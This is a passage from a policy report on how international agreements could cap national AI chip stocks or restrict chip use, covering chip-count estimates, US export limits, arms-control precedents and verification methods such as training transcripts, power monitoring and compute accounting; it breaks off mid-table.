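# Capping AI Chip Stocks or Restricting Chip Use in International Agreements

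## AI chips and the kinds of limit an agreement could set

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, either by capping how many a state holds or by restricting only how they are used. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted several. Governments already treat the chips as strategic goods. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An export control is one country's policy towards another, but a treaty limit would also apply to its signatories' own data centres, and each state would want some way to check on the others.

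Chips attract this attention because the other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms and datasets, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues for focusing on hardware because chips are physical and countable, they sit in large data centres that are easier to monitor than code, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

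### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models, which consists of vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions, many of them done at once. Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are examples. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, an H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and an AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

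A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros). Larger runs may well have taken place since, but developers of closed models seldom publish the figure.

Speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's specified speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Real computations fall short of that peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A computation's utilisation is the share of the peak it achieves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty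 with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes 50% utilisation when estimating what training runs cost.

At 50% utilization, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One chip would need about 16,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, while 100,000 would need about two months. (With more precise 16-bit numbers, the chips run at roughly half the speed, so both times double.) Frontier developers, who work on the most capable models, therefore buy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They split the work among the chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers house many of them together in a few buildings.

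Training creates or modifies a model by adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks, while inference is a stream of much smaller jobs that continues for as long as people use the model. A chip's owner can switch it between training and inference, so counting chips does not reveal how much training is going on.

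Chips differ so much in speed that counting them also requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty simply counted chips, every state would have a reason to replace old chips with faster ones.

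The H100-equivalent is based on chips' paper specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, on which inference depends heavily. According to a November 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A state could therefore stay under a cap in H100-equivalents and still gain a good deal of inference capacity by choosing its chips well.

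### Five limits

An agreement could limit at least five different things, and each would give inspectors a different job.

| Limit | Quantity limited | Fact an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stock cap | Computing capacity on a state's territory or under its control, in H100-equivalents | The declared chips add up to no more than the cap, and there are no undeclared ones |
| Production limit | New AI chips that a state makes or imports in a given period | How many chips left the factories or crossed the border, and that no factory or route is missing from the count |
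| Limit on chips per unmonitored site | H100-equivalents at any single site that inspectors do not monitor | No unmonitored site holds more than the permitted number |
| Training threshold | Total FLOP in one training run | No run went over the threshold, including runs split between sites or into stages |
| Ban by purpose | None; the rule concerns the aim of the computation | What the people running the chips are trying to make or do |

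To check a stock cap, inspectors can count the racks in declared data centres, but it is harder to be sure there are no undeclared ones. A production limit is easier to monitor, at least for now, because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC, these include the three companies that make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the lithography machines for the most advanced factories. But a production limit doesn't restrict chips already in service, which last for years.

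Unlike the other limits, the limit on chips per unmonitored site does not restrict a country's total, so a state could have a thousand small sites and still comply. Its purpose is to force any cluster big enough for serious training into a facility where inspectors can see what it does. The permitted number would have to be small, because 1,000 H100s working together at the speed given above perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and Scher and colleagues want to prohibit training altogether at that level.

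Scher and colleagues' plan is also the clearest example of a training threshold. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are strict. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the upper threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was about four times that threshold. To enforce such a rule, inspectors must know what the chips computed as well as where they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some of this verification feasible today or in the near future, including checking how much computing goes to training and how much to inference.

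An agreement could ban computation by purpose, whatever the size of the run. It might forbid, for example, any computation meant to produce a superintelligence or to guide weapons without human control. The chemical and biological weapons treaties follow this principle. Unlike a FLOP threshold, such a ban would still apply if developers used more efficient algorithms to reach the same result with less computation. However, counting chips or metering power does not reveal what a developer intends.

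Negotiators could combine these limits, and most published proposals count chips mainly to enforce a rule on their use. This may be one reason the phrase "compute cap" is used inconsistently. In a 2023 treaty proposal, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil called for a "Global Compute Cap", meaning a limit on the computation that goes into any one AI system. Others use the term for a limit on the chips a country may have.

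To avoid ambiguity, this report uses *stock cap* for a limit on the chips a state holds and *training threshold* for a limit on the computation used in a single training run. The two have very different effects in practice. Under a stock cap of one million H100-equivalents, a state could legally repeat Grok 4's training run in about six days by using all its chips for it. Under a training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP with no stock cap, a state could legally own ten million H100s if it used them only for inference and for training runs below the threshold.

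### How many chips there are

Nobody has an exact count, because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. The best public estimate is in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026): by the end of 2025 the industry had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes months, so the capacity actually running at that date was probably between 12 and 16 million. (Epoch AI also estimates that the industry had shipped about 20 million individual chips by then. That the two figures match is a coincidence of older, weaker chips and newer, stronger ones balancing out.)

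These numbers are uncertain. For most of the ranges in the Epoch AI sales database, the high end is about twice the low end. The database covers only the five largest designers and does not subtract retired chips, although Epoch AI thinks retirements make little difference because the stock is so young.

They are also going out of date quickly. The world stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow at a similar rate in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Sales so far also suggest rapid growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of everything sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. A treaty that froze stocks "at the present level" would therefore set a very different cap depending on the month in which the states signed it.

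Most of this capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where chips ended up. The October 2026 summary on its *Geopolitics of AI* page puts the shares since 2022 at 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, including chips made in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75% and 15%, but its dataset covered only large computing clusters. Applying the newer shares to the end-2025 total gives about 14 million H100-equivalents for the United States and about 2 million for China.

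The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. In *Weekly*, the newsletter chipbriefing quotes a *New York Times* report that Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, little more than half of what the customs-based share implies. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. A Chinese company can own chips in Malaysia, and an agreement capping stocks would have to specify whether those chips count toward China's total, Malaysia's, or both.

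Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China's chip stock. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's total. The difference between the low and high estimates is larger than the entire stock that the *New York Times* attributed to Chinese companies. If China declared its holdings, American officials working from public estimates would struggle to tell whether the declaration was accurate to within a factor of two.

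China's own production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. An equal cap would therefore require more of the United States than of China. At the end of 2025, a cap of 5 million H100-equivalents would have made the United States scrap or shut down most of its chips, while China could have more than doubled its stock.

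A large part of the world's AI chip capacity has little to do with frontier models. The five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos, rank advertisements or serve the customers of cloud companies. A stock cap would apply to the chips used for these purposes too, whereas a training threshold would not affect them.

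### Where diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits how many AI chips a state may hold or how it may use them. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, and neither quoted passage mentions chips. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for the technology, while China calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

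The follow-up has been modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Of the five limits in the table, this is closest to a ban by purpose, though it covers how armed forces use finished systems and does not restrict training. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

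The two governments are moving apart on chips. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. For now, US export policy is the only limit on China's chip stock, and the US stock has no limit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

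## How a cap on national chip stocks would work

Under a stock cap, each state would keep an account of its AI chips, and inspectors would compare the balance with the agreed maximum. The sum is simple:

*closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − certified destruction*

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. They call the difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for", and a chip account would have a similar gap.

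### Keeping the account

The states would first have to agree on a unit for measuring chip stocks. One candidate is the H100-equivalent. Another is total processing performance (TPP), used in US export law, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Whichever unit the states chose, they would need to list the value of each chip model and update the list whenever a new model came out.

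They would also need a performance floor, so that the processor in a games console does not count. Manufacturers can design chips that sit just below any floor, a problem the US Commerce Department has already faced in writing export controls. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance for their silicon area. The lower threshold is meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips instead. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some faster chips eligible for sale to China, but only below a certain memory speed and only if an independent laboratory tests samples from each shipment. A treaty could borrow both the memory speed limit and the sample tests.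 Memory speed matters for inference, which the H100-equivalent measures poorly, and the tests would show whether a chip is as slow as its maker claims.

Each state would then declare how many chips of each model it has, at which sites, and who owns them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for such a register. Some governments would first have to collect the data. Malaysia's trade minister announced only in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Other states could check a declaration against the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, which know their customers but not always where the chips ended up.

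After the first declaration, each state would add new chips to its account as they are made domestically or imported. The United States already collects the data needed to record imports for some shipments. Exporters who use an exemption for American companies in five countries must report the buyer, destination, model, TPP, quantity and date every month. If every state kept such records, each export in one account should match an import in another, and an export without a match would be an early sign of smuggling.

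Chips also leave the count when they break or become obsolete. A state could abuse this by writing off working chips and moving them to a secret site, so a chip would have to stay in the count until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

The table shows a year's entries for an imaginary state with a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents.

| Entry | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 910,000 | The state's declaration, sellers' records, visits to sites |
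| Domestic production | + 50,000 | Factory records and inspections |
| Imports | + 130,000 | Customs records, exporters' monthly reports |
| Exports | − 10,000 | Matching entry in the importing state's account |
| Certified destruction | − 80,000 | Inspectors' certificates |
| Closing stock | 1,000,000 | |

The state has used up its cap. From now on it can add a chip only by destroying or exporting one of equal value.

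### Where the count is reliable and where it fails

AI chips are easier to count than most goods, partly because inspectors could watch most of the world's production at a few factories. The chips are also expensive enough that owners keep track of them, and a few thousand missing chips would be noticeable in an owner's accounts. An H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, cost about $27,000 in early 2026, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

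Large sites are also hard to hide because of the power they use. The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer* estimates that 75,000 H200s are enough for a data centre of roughly 100 megawatts, which works out at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else in the building. A secret site with 20,000 chips would therefore draw about 27 megawatts, as much as some 20,000 American homes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to find such a site without its government's permission. Satellites can pick up cooling units and waste heat, grid data can reveal unexplained power use, and customs records can show more chips entering a region than its declared data centres need.

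They also list countermeasures. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a lake, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would be hard to notice. Spreading the chips out would be cheaper. If the state divided its 20,000 chips among a hundred sites, each site would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket. Wasil and colleagues concede that power measurements may catch only large violations. Scattered chips are poorly suited to a big training run, but they work well for inference. They would also count toward a stock cap, so inspectors could not ignore them as they could under a limit on chips per site.

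Chips that a state acquired before the agreement are the hardest to account for. If a state left 50,000 of them out of its first declaration and nobody noticed, its declared total would stay wrong even if every later entry were accurate. Customs monitoring would not catch the omission, because those chips would have crossed the border years earlier. The problem would shrink slightly over time, because chips wear out and the state would have to replace them secretly to maintain its hidden stock.

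Smuggling would provide some chips, as it already does in China on a large scale, and the incentive is growing. In November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at $2.8 million. Smuggling routes also change quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the United States tightened controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. It predicted that new controls there would push the trade to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, the Commerce Department named Brazil, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as having a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions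 on sale of AI chips abroad*).

China has no duty to help enforce American export controls, but a treaty capping chip stocks would commit it to declaring every chip that enters the country. This would help against smuggling by private firms if the Chinese government wants to comply. If the government itself is cheating, inspectors would find smuggled chips no more easily than American customs officers do now.

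Domestic production leaves no customs record, so inspectors would need access to the factories. Counting silicon wafers would not be enough, because some of the chips on every wafer are defective and only the manufacturer knows precisely how many. If 60% of the chips work and the factory reports 58%, it could secretly divert one working chip in thirty. For now, undeclared domestic production matters less than smuggling because China produces so few advanced chips, but it would matter more as Huawei and its suppliers expanded.

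### What a 2 percent error means

Suppose inspectors know the balance in the table only to within 2 percent. If the balance is 1 million chips, the true total could be anywhere from 980,000 to 1,020,000.

This matters more the closer the state is to its cap. If it had declared 700,000 chips, even the highest plausible total would be within the cap. If it had declared 1 million, inspectors could not tell whether it was in violation. Most states that want AI chips will eventually be this close to their caps, because a cap that left every state plenty of room would not restrict any of them.

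If the cap were 1,000,000 chips, negotiators could decide that inspectors should raise the alarm only above 1,020,000. Every state could then hide 20,000 chips at little risk. Negotiators could instead require states to keep their declared stock below 980,000. An honest state would then forgo 20,000 chips, worth about $540 million at the H200's price, because the inspectors' count is uncertain.

Twenty thousand H100s is a small stock by frontier developers' standards, and would take about nine and a half months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. But it would take only about 14 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues want to ban training. So a 2 percent error might be tolerable under an agreement that only aims to keep states roughly equal, but far too large under one that aims to stop dangerous training.

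The same percentage error also amounts to more chips when the stock is larger. At the end of 2025, 2 percent of the Chinese stock was about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and 2 percent of the American stock was about 280,000.

More careful counting helps with only some errors. If inspectors visit a thousand sites with a thousand chips each and miscount every site by up to 20, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the mistakes mostly cancel out and the total is wrong by a few hundred. A missed building, a smuggling route or a false destruction certificate always makes the declared stock too low, so these errors don't cancel out. A gap of 20,000 chips would almost certainly come from errors like these, and recounting the declared chips would not close it.

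### Quantity limits in US export policy

Nobody has tried a stock cap, but as part of its export policy the United States has adopted or considered several numerical limits on other countries' chips.

The most ambitious was the diffusion rule of January 2025, the *Framework* that contains the TPP thresholds above. It put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained shut out. Every country in between got the same allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. A country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes a public dashboard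 for tracking how much of its allocation each country had used. The count started with exports from 1 January 2025, so the allocation capped what a country could add to its stock and left out the chips it already had.

The officials chose the number so that middle-group countries could develop any model short of the frontier. However, a uniform number made little sense for countries of such different sizes, and the Carnegie Endowment expected India to hit its limit quickly. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) warned clients that the rule had set importers in the same country racing each other for the available quota.

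The cap also had exceptions that could let in more chips than the cap itself. Companies that met strict security requirements got their own allocations, which did not count toward the country's. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, one such company could obtain more than six times as much as the rest of its country combined. Small buyers could each import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that a company could multiply this allowance by setting up shell organisations. Thirty of them could import 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year allocation.

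Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The episode therefore does not show whether officials could have kept accurate accounts. It does suggest that exceptions deserve as much attention as the size of the cap, and that a limit set by one government alone may be dropped after the next election.

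The limits for China have changed even faster. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters may ship China at most half as many chips of a given model as they have sold in the United States. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted by iTnews, estimated that this would allow about 2 million chips. The administration had separately set an upper bound of 1 million. In March, Bloomberg reported in The Business Times that officials were considering a cap of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted. By August, each company was allowed up to 100,000, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

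The 75,000 figure had some technical basis. A million H200s in one place would make one of the world's largest supercomputers, whereas 75,000 are enough for a medium-sized data centre. The officials also planned to count AMD's MI325, a rival chip of similar performance, toward the same cap, so that buyers couldn't double their allowance by using two suppliers. But the figures ranged from 75,000 per company to 2 million in total within a few months, which looks more like the result of a political struggle than of a calculation. A treaty cap would come out of the same kind of bargaining, with a second government involved.

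For months these caps made no practical difference, because so few chips arrived. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing also had to approve the purchases, and it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. When the first deliveries came in August, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. If a treaty counted chips by territory, the chips held outside the mainland would count toward another country's stock.

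The newest US limit, from November 2026, deals with this problem because it is based on who uses the chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives a company with headquarters in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large job between two buildings. But a Chinese company could still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres.

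Enforcing this limit is harder than counting imported chips. A data centre can cross the threshold years after its chips arrive by taking on a new customer, and the operator then needs a licence for chips it already has. The operator must know who owns its customers, including those that come through intermediaries. Computing used only to recommend products or videos is exempt, so someone also has to know what the chips are being used for. This makes the limit on quantity partly a limit on use. It is too early to know whether it works, because data centres that already serve such companies have until February 2027 to get a licence.

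### Naval and nuclear precedents

States have agreed to numerical limits on their weapons before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited total battleship tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It had most of the parts a chip cap would need. The negotiators defined a unit, "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. They also specified how navies had to scrap surplus ships, and they scrapped dozens.

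The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. All five countries began building cruisers right at the 10,000-ton limit, and several Japanese and Italian ships secretly exceeded it. In 1930 the three largest navies agreed to cap cruisers as well, but Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

If a stock cap ignored chips below some performance threshold, states could buy unlimited numbers of the best chips under it. Nvidia has already designed a chip to fit under a similar threshold in American export controls. Its H20, made for the Chinese market, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and has faster memory than the H100.

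If negotiators cap a unit because it is easy to count, countries can keep to the cap and still build up their arsenals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after signing SALT I in 1972. The agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Satellites could see these, and Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that each side verified the agreement with its own intelligence, without inspectors. But SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. America's Minuteman III carried three, and the Soviet SS-18 up to ten. Both countries' warhead totals rose steeply during the 1970s while the caps on launchers held.

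START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 after nine years of talks, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and a total of 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads. The count was incomplete, because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. Inspectors could examine individual missiles to check that they carried no more warheads than the number assigned to their type. Such visits can expose military secrets, which is one reason states resist them.

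Lamberth and Scharre think these complicated treaties had the advantage of needing only two parties. A chip cap could also start with two, because the United States and China together have about four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity. But so many chips reach China through other countries that those countries would have to keep records of their chips too.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents resembles START's rule for missiles, since each type counts according to its capability. However, the unit measures only how many operations a chip can perform, and developers keep finding ways to produce better AI models with the same number of operations.

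## How limits on chip use would be checked

Under a use limit such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to show that none of its declared chips were used for a forbidden run and that it has no undeclared chips that could have carried one out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to break a limit on chip use. An operator could describe its work falsely, describe it honestly and hope that nobody notices the breach, run undeclared work on declared chips, or run it on chips that inspectors don't know about. A state that wanted to cheat would pick the one least likely to be detected, so a strict check on one does little good if the check on another is lax.

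The state could also split a forbidden run, doing 60% of it on declared chips and the rest on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin to address this. If inspectors look for anything above 5 × 10²³ FLOP on either set of chips, the two parts can't total more than 10²⁴ FLOP without being noticed.

A limit on chip use still requires counting chips, because finding hidden ones takes the same registers, factory visits and customs records as a stock cap. Inspectors could ignore ordinary processors and most consumer graphics cards, but ignoring small data centres is riskier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model over long-distance links, could let several clusters of about 5,000 chips work as a single large one. Harack, Trager and colleagues,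 in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make the worst-case assumption that such training loses almost no efficiency. On that assumption, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### Logs and re-running

Verification starts with the operator's own records. A basic log lists each job, the model involved, whether the job was training or inference, and how much computing it used. Such a log is easy to keep, but an operator could falsify it by recording one large training run as many small, unrelated jobs.

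A training transcript is a record with everything someone else would need to repeat a training run. It contains the code, data, and settings, the random numbers that set the starting weights, and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved at intervals).

Inspectors can test a transcript without repeating the whole run. For training, they pick a random stretch between two checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data from the first checkpoint, and see whether the result matches the second. For inference, they re-run a random sample of the queries and compare the answers. Because transcripts contain a developer's most valuable secrets, these checks would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors would control the chips, and the operator would control what information leaves, which ideally would be only the result of the check.

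Re-running a random sample of a transcript's segments works well when many of them are false. Suppose 100 of a transcript's 1,000 segments are false. If inspectors re-run 50 at random, they have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one false segment. But if the operator has joined the records of two separate runs, the only false segment may be at the join, and a sample of 50 would include it just 5% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that take little compute on every segment, in addition to full re-runs of a few.

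Some of those tests come from experiments that Choi and colleagues published in 2023. They proposed that developers choose the starting weights and the order of the data at random, in a way that inspectors can confirm, which makes it hard to prepare a fake transcript in advance. They also checked whether the model at each checkpoint was unusually good at the data it had just seen, as a genuinely trained model should be. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random data order is also impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model produces its training data as it goes.

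Honest operators can also fail a re-run, because the same code may give slightly different results each time. Rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add up numbers. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences and investigate large ones. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove this variation from inference with little overhead. For training, they report that in some experiments the variation looked small compared with the signs of cheating.

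Even a perfect match proves only that the declared job produces the declared result. The chips might also have done other work, and inspectors have to know how heavily the chips were used to rule that out.

### Power, heat and network traffic

Sensors outside the chips can measure their power draw, their temperature and the traffic between them without access to the code running on the chips. Large training runs sometimes produce an obvious pattern in these measurements. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1, when so many chips started and paused together that the data centre's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts.

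An operator trying to hide a violation could smooth out such patterns. Scher and Thiergart give the example of making a training run look like inference by running it 20% slower, a slowdown any government could accept. They suggest calibrating the sensors on site. An inspector would read the code while the operator runs its usual permitted jobs, and record their power use and network traffic. After that, inspectors would need only the sensors, and would ask to see code again if the readings departed from the recorded pattern. It is unclear how stable these patterns are over time. Inspectors would also need to be sure that the code they read was the code running on the chips.

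A more robust option is to make large training runs physically impractical. During training, groups of chips work on different data and then combine their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. Inference does not require this exchange. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

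Training a model across pods produces far more traffic than using one to generate text. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of gradients takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a training run exchanges gradients many thousands of times. A pod that generates 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second sends out less than a megabyte a second. Over a link limited to that rate, a single exchange of gradients would take more than two days. Inspectors could check the cables and switches and leave cameras to watch them, without seeing any code.

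The slow links would also restrict some permitted work, since models that handle images or video need far more traffic. Better methods of distributed training would weaken the limit because they need fewer and smaller exchanges, and the line between training and inference is becoming less clear. A pod can also serve as a small training cluster. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days. Slow links might be enough to enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but inspectors enforcing a threshold of 10²⁴ would also need smaller pods or some way to rule out a three-month run inside one.

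The draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let inspectors impose limits of this kind. Article VII would also let them restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision. If the available methods can't give enough assurance about some chips, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stay off. This gives the operator a reason to make its work easy to check.

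### Inspectors, cameras and staff

Most of these methods require physical access. Inspectors can match serial numbers with the register, check that nobody has bypassed a meter or rewired the network, and install cameras to record anyone opening a rack. A permanent presence has a precedent in the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each other's country around the clock from 1988.

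Cameras cannot show what a chip is calculating. Inspectors could find out by reading all the code that runs in a data centre, which requires no new technology, but this would expose secrets that governments may come to guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

Inspectors could also learn about a forbidden run from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names in the published credits for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. They suggest that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office run by the inspectors, so that an employer can't tell who has reported something. Interviews might also expose a lie that an employee didn't intend to reveal.

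Whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence can each uncover any of the four kinds of violation, including hidden chips. Nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government, which could give the prohibited work to a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance. The team needed may also get smaller as AI does more of the programming.

### Mechanisms in or beside the chip

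Some checks could run on the chip itself. Many AI chips already have a form of secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software, and a secret key for signing messages. With suitable software, a chip could produce a signed certificate for every job, linking the resulting model to the code and data used to produce it. Inspectors could also require each chip to have a licence that is valid for a set time or number of operations. The chip would stop working unless they renewed the licence.

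In principle this is the most precise method, because inspectors would not have to guess from outside what a chip was doing. But the state under inspection owns the chips, can take them apart and may have made them. If it extracted the secret key, it could forge certificates. Chipmakers have struggled to make such hardware secure. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws found during 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD technologies.

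Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and by the end of 2025 the industry had shipped about five times that many AI chips.

A separate device beside the chip would avoid some of these problems. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is a small secure processor sealed in a box with the AI chip. Opening the box would destroy the chip. The processor could count operations, save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the log, or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. The processor doesn't need to be fast, so engineers could keep it simple and fit it to chips already in service. Each government would still have to be convinced that the other had not built a back door into the design, and factories would have to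 produce millions of the devices.

### Compute accounting

None of these methods covers everything that happens in a data centre. Compute accounting combines their results in a subtraction:

*remainder = what the chips could have done − declared work that inspectors have verified*

If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the declared chips have not carried one out.

A facility that runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 50% utilisation could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors have to account for at least 96% of that computation. The table shows how an honest operator could fall well short of that share.

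| Item | FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Why inspectors can't simply dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 50% utilisation | 25.9 | |
| Chips idle 5% of the time | − 1.3 | The chips may have been secretly busy |
| Work ran at 45% utilisation | − 2.5 | At 50%, the same work would have left time for something else |
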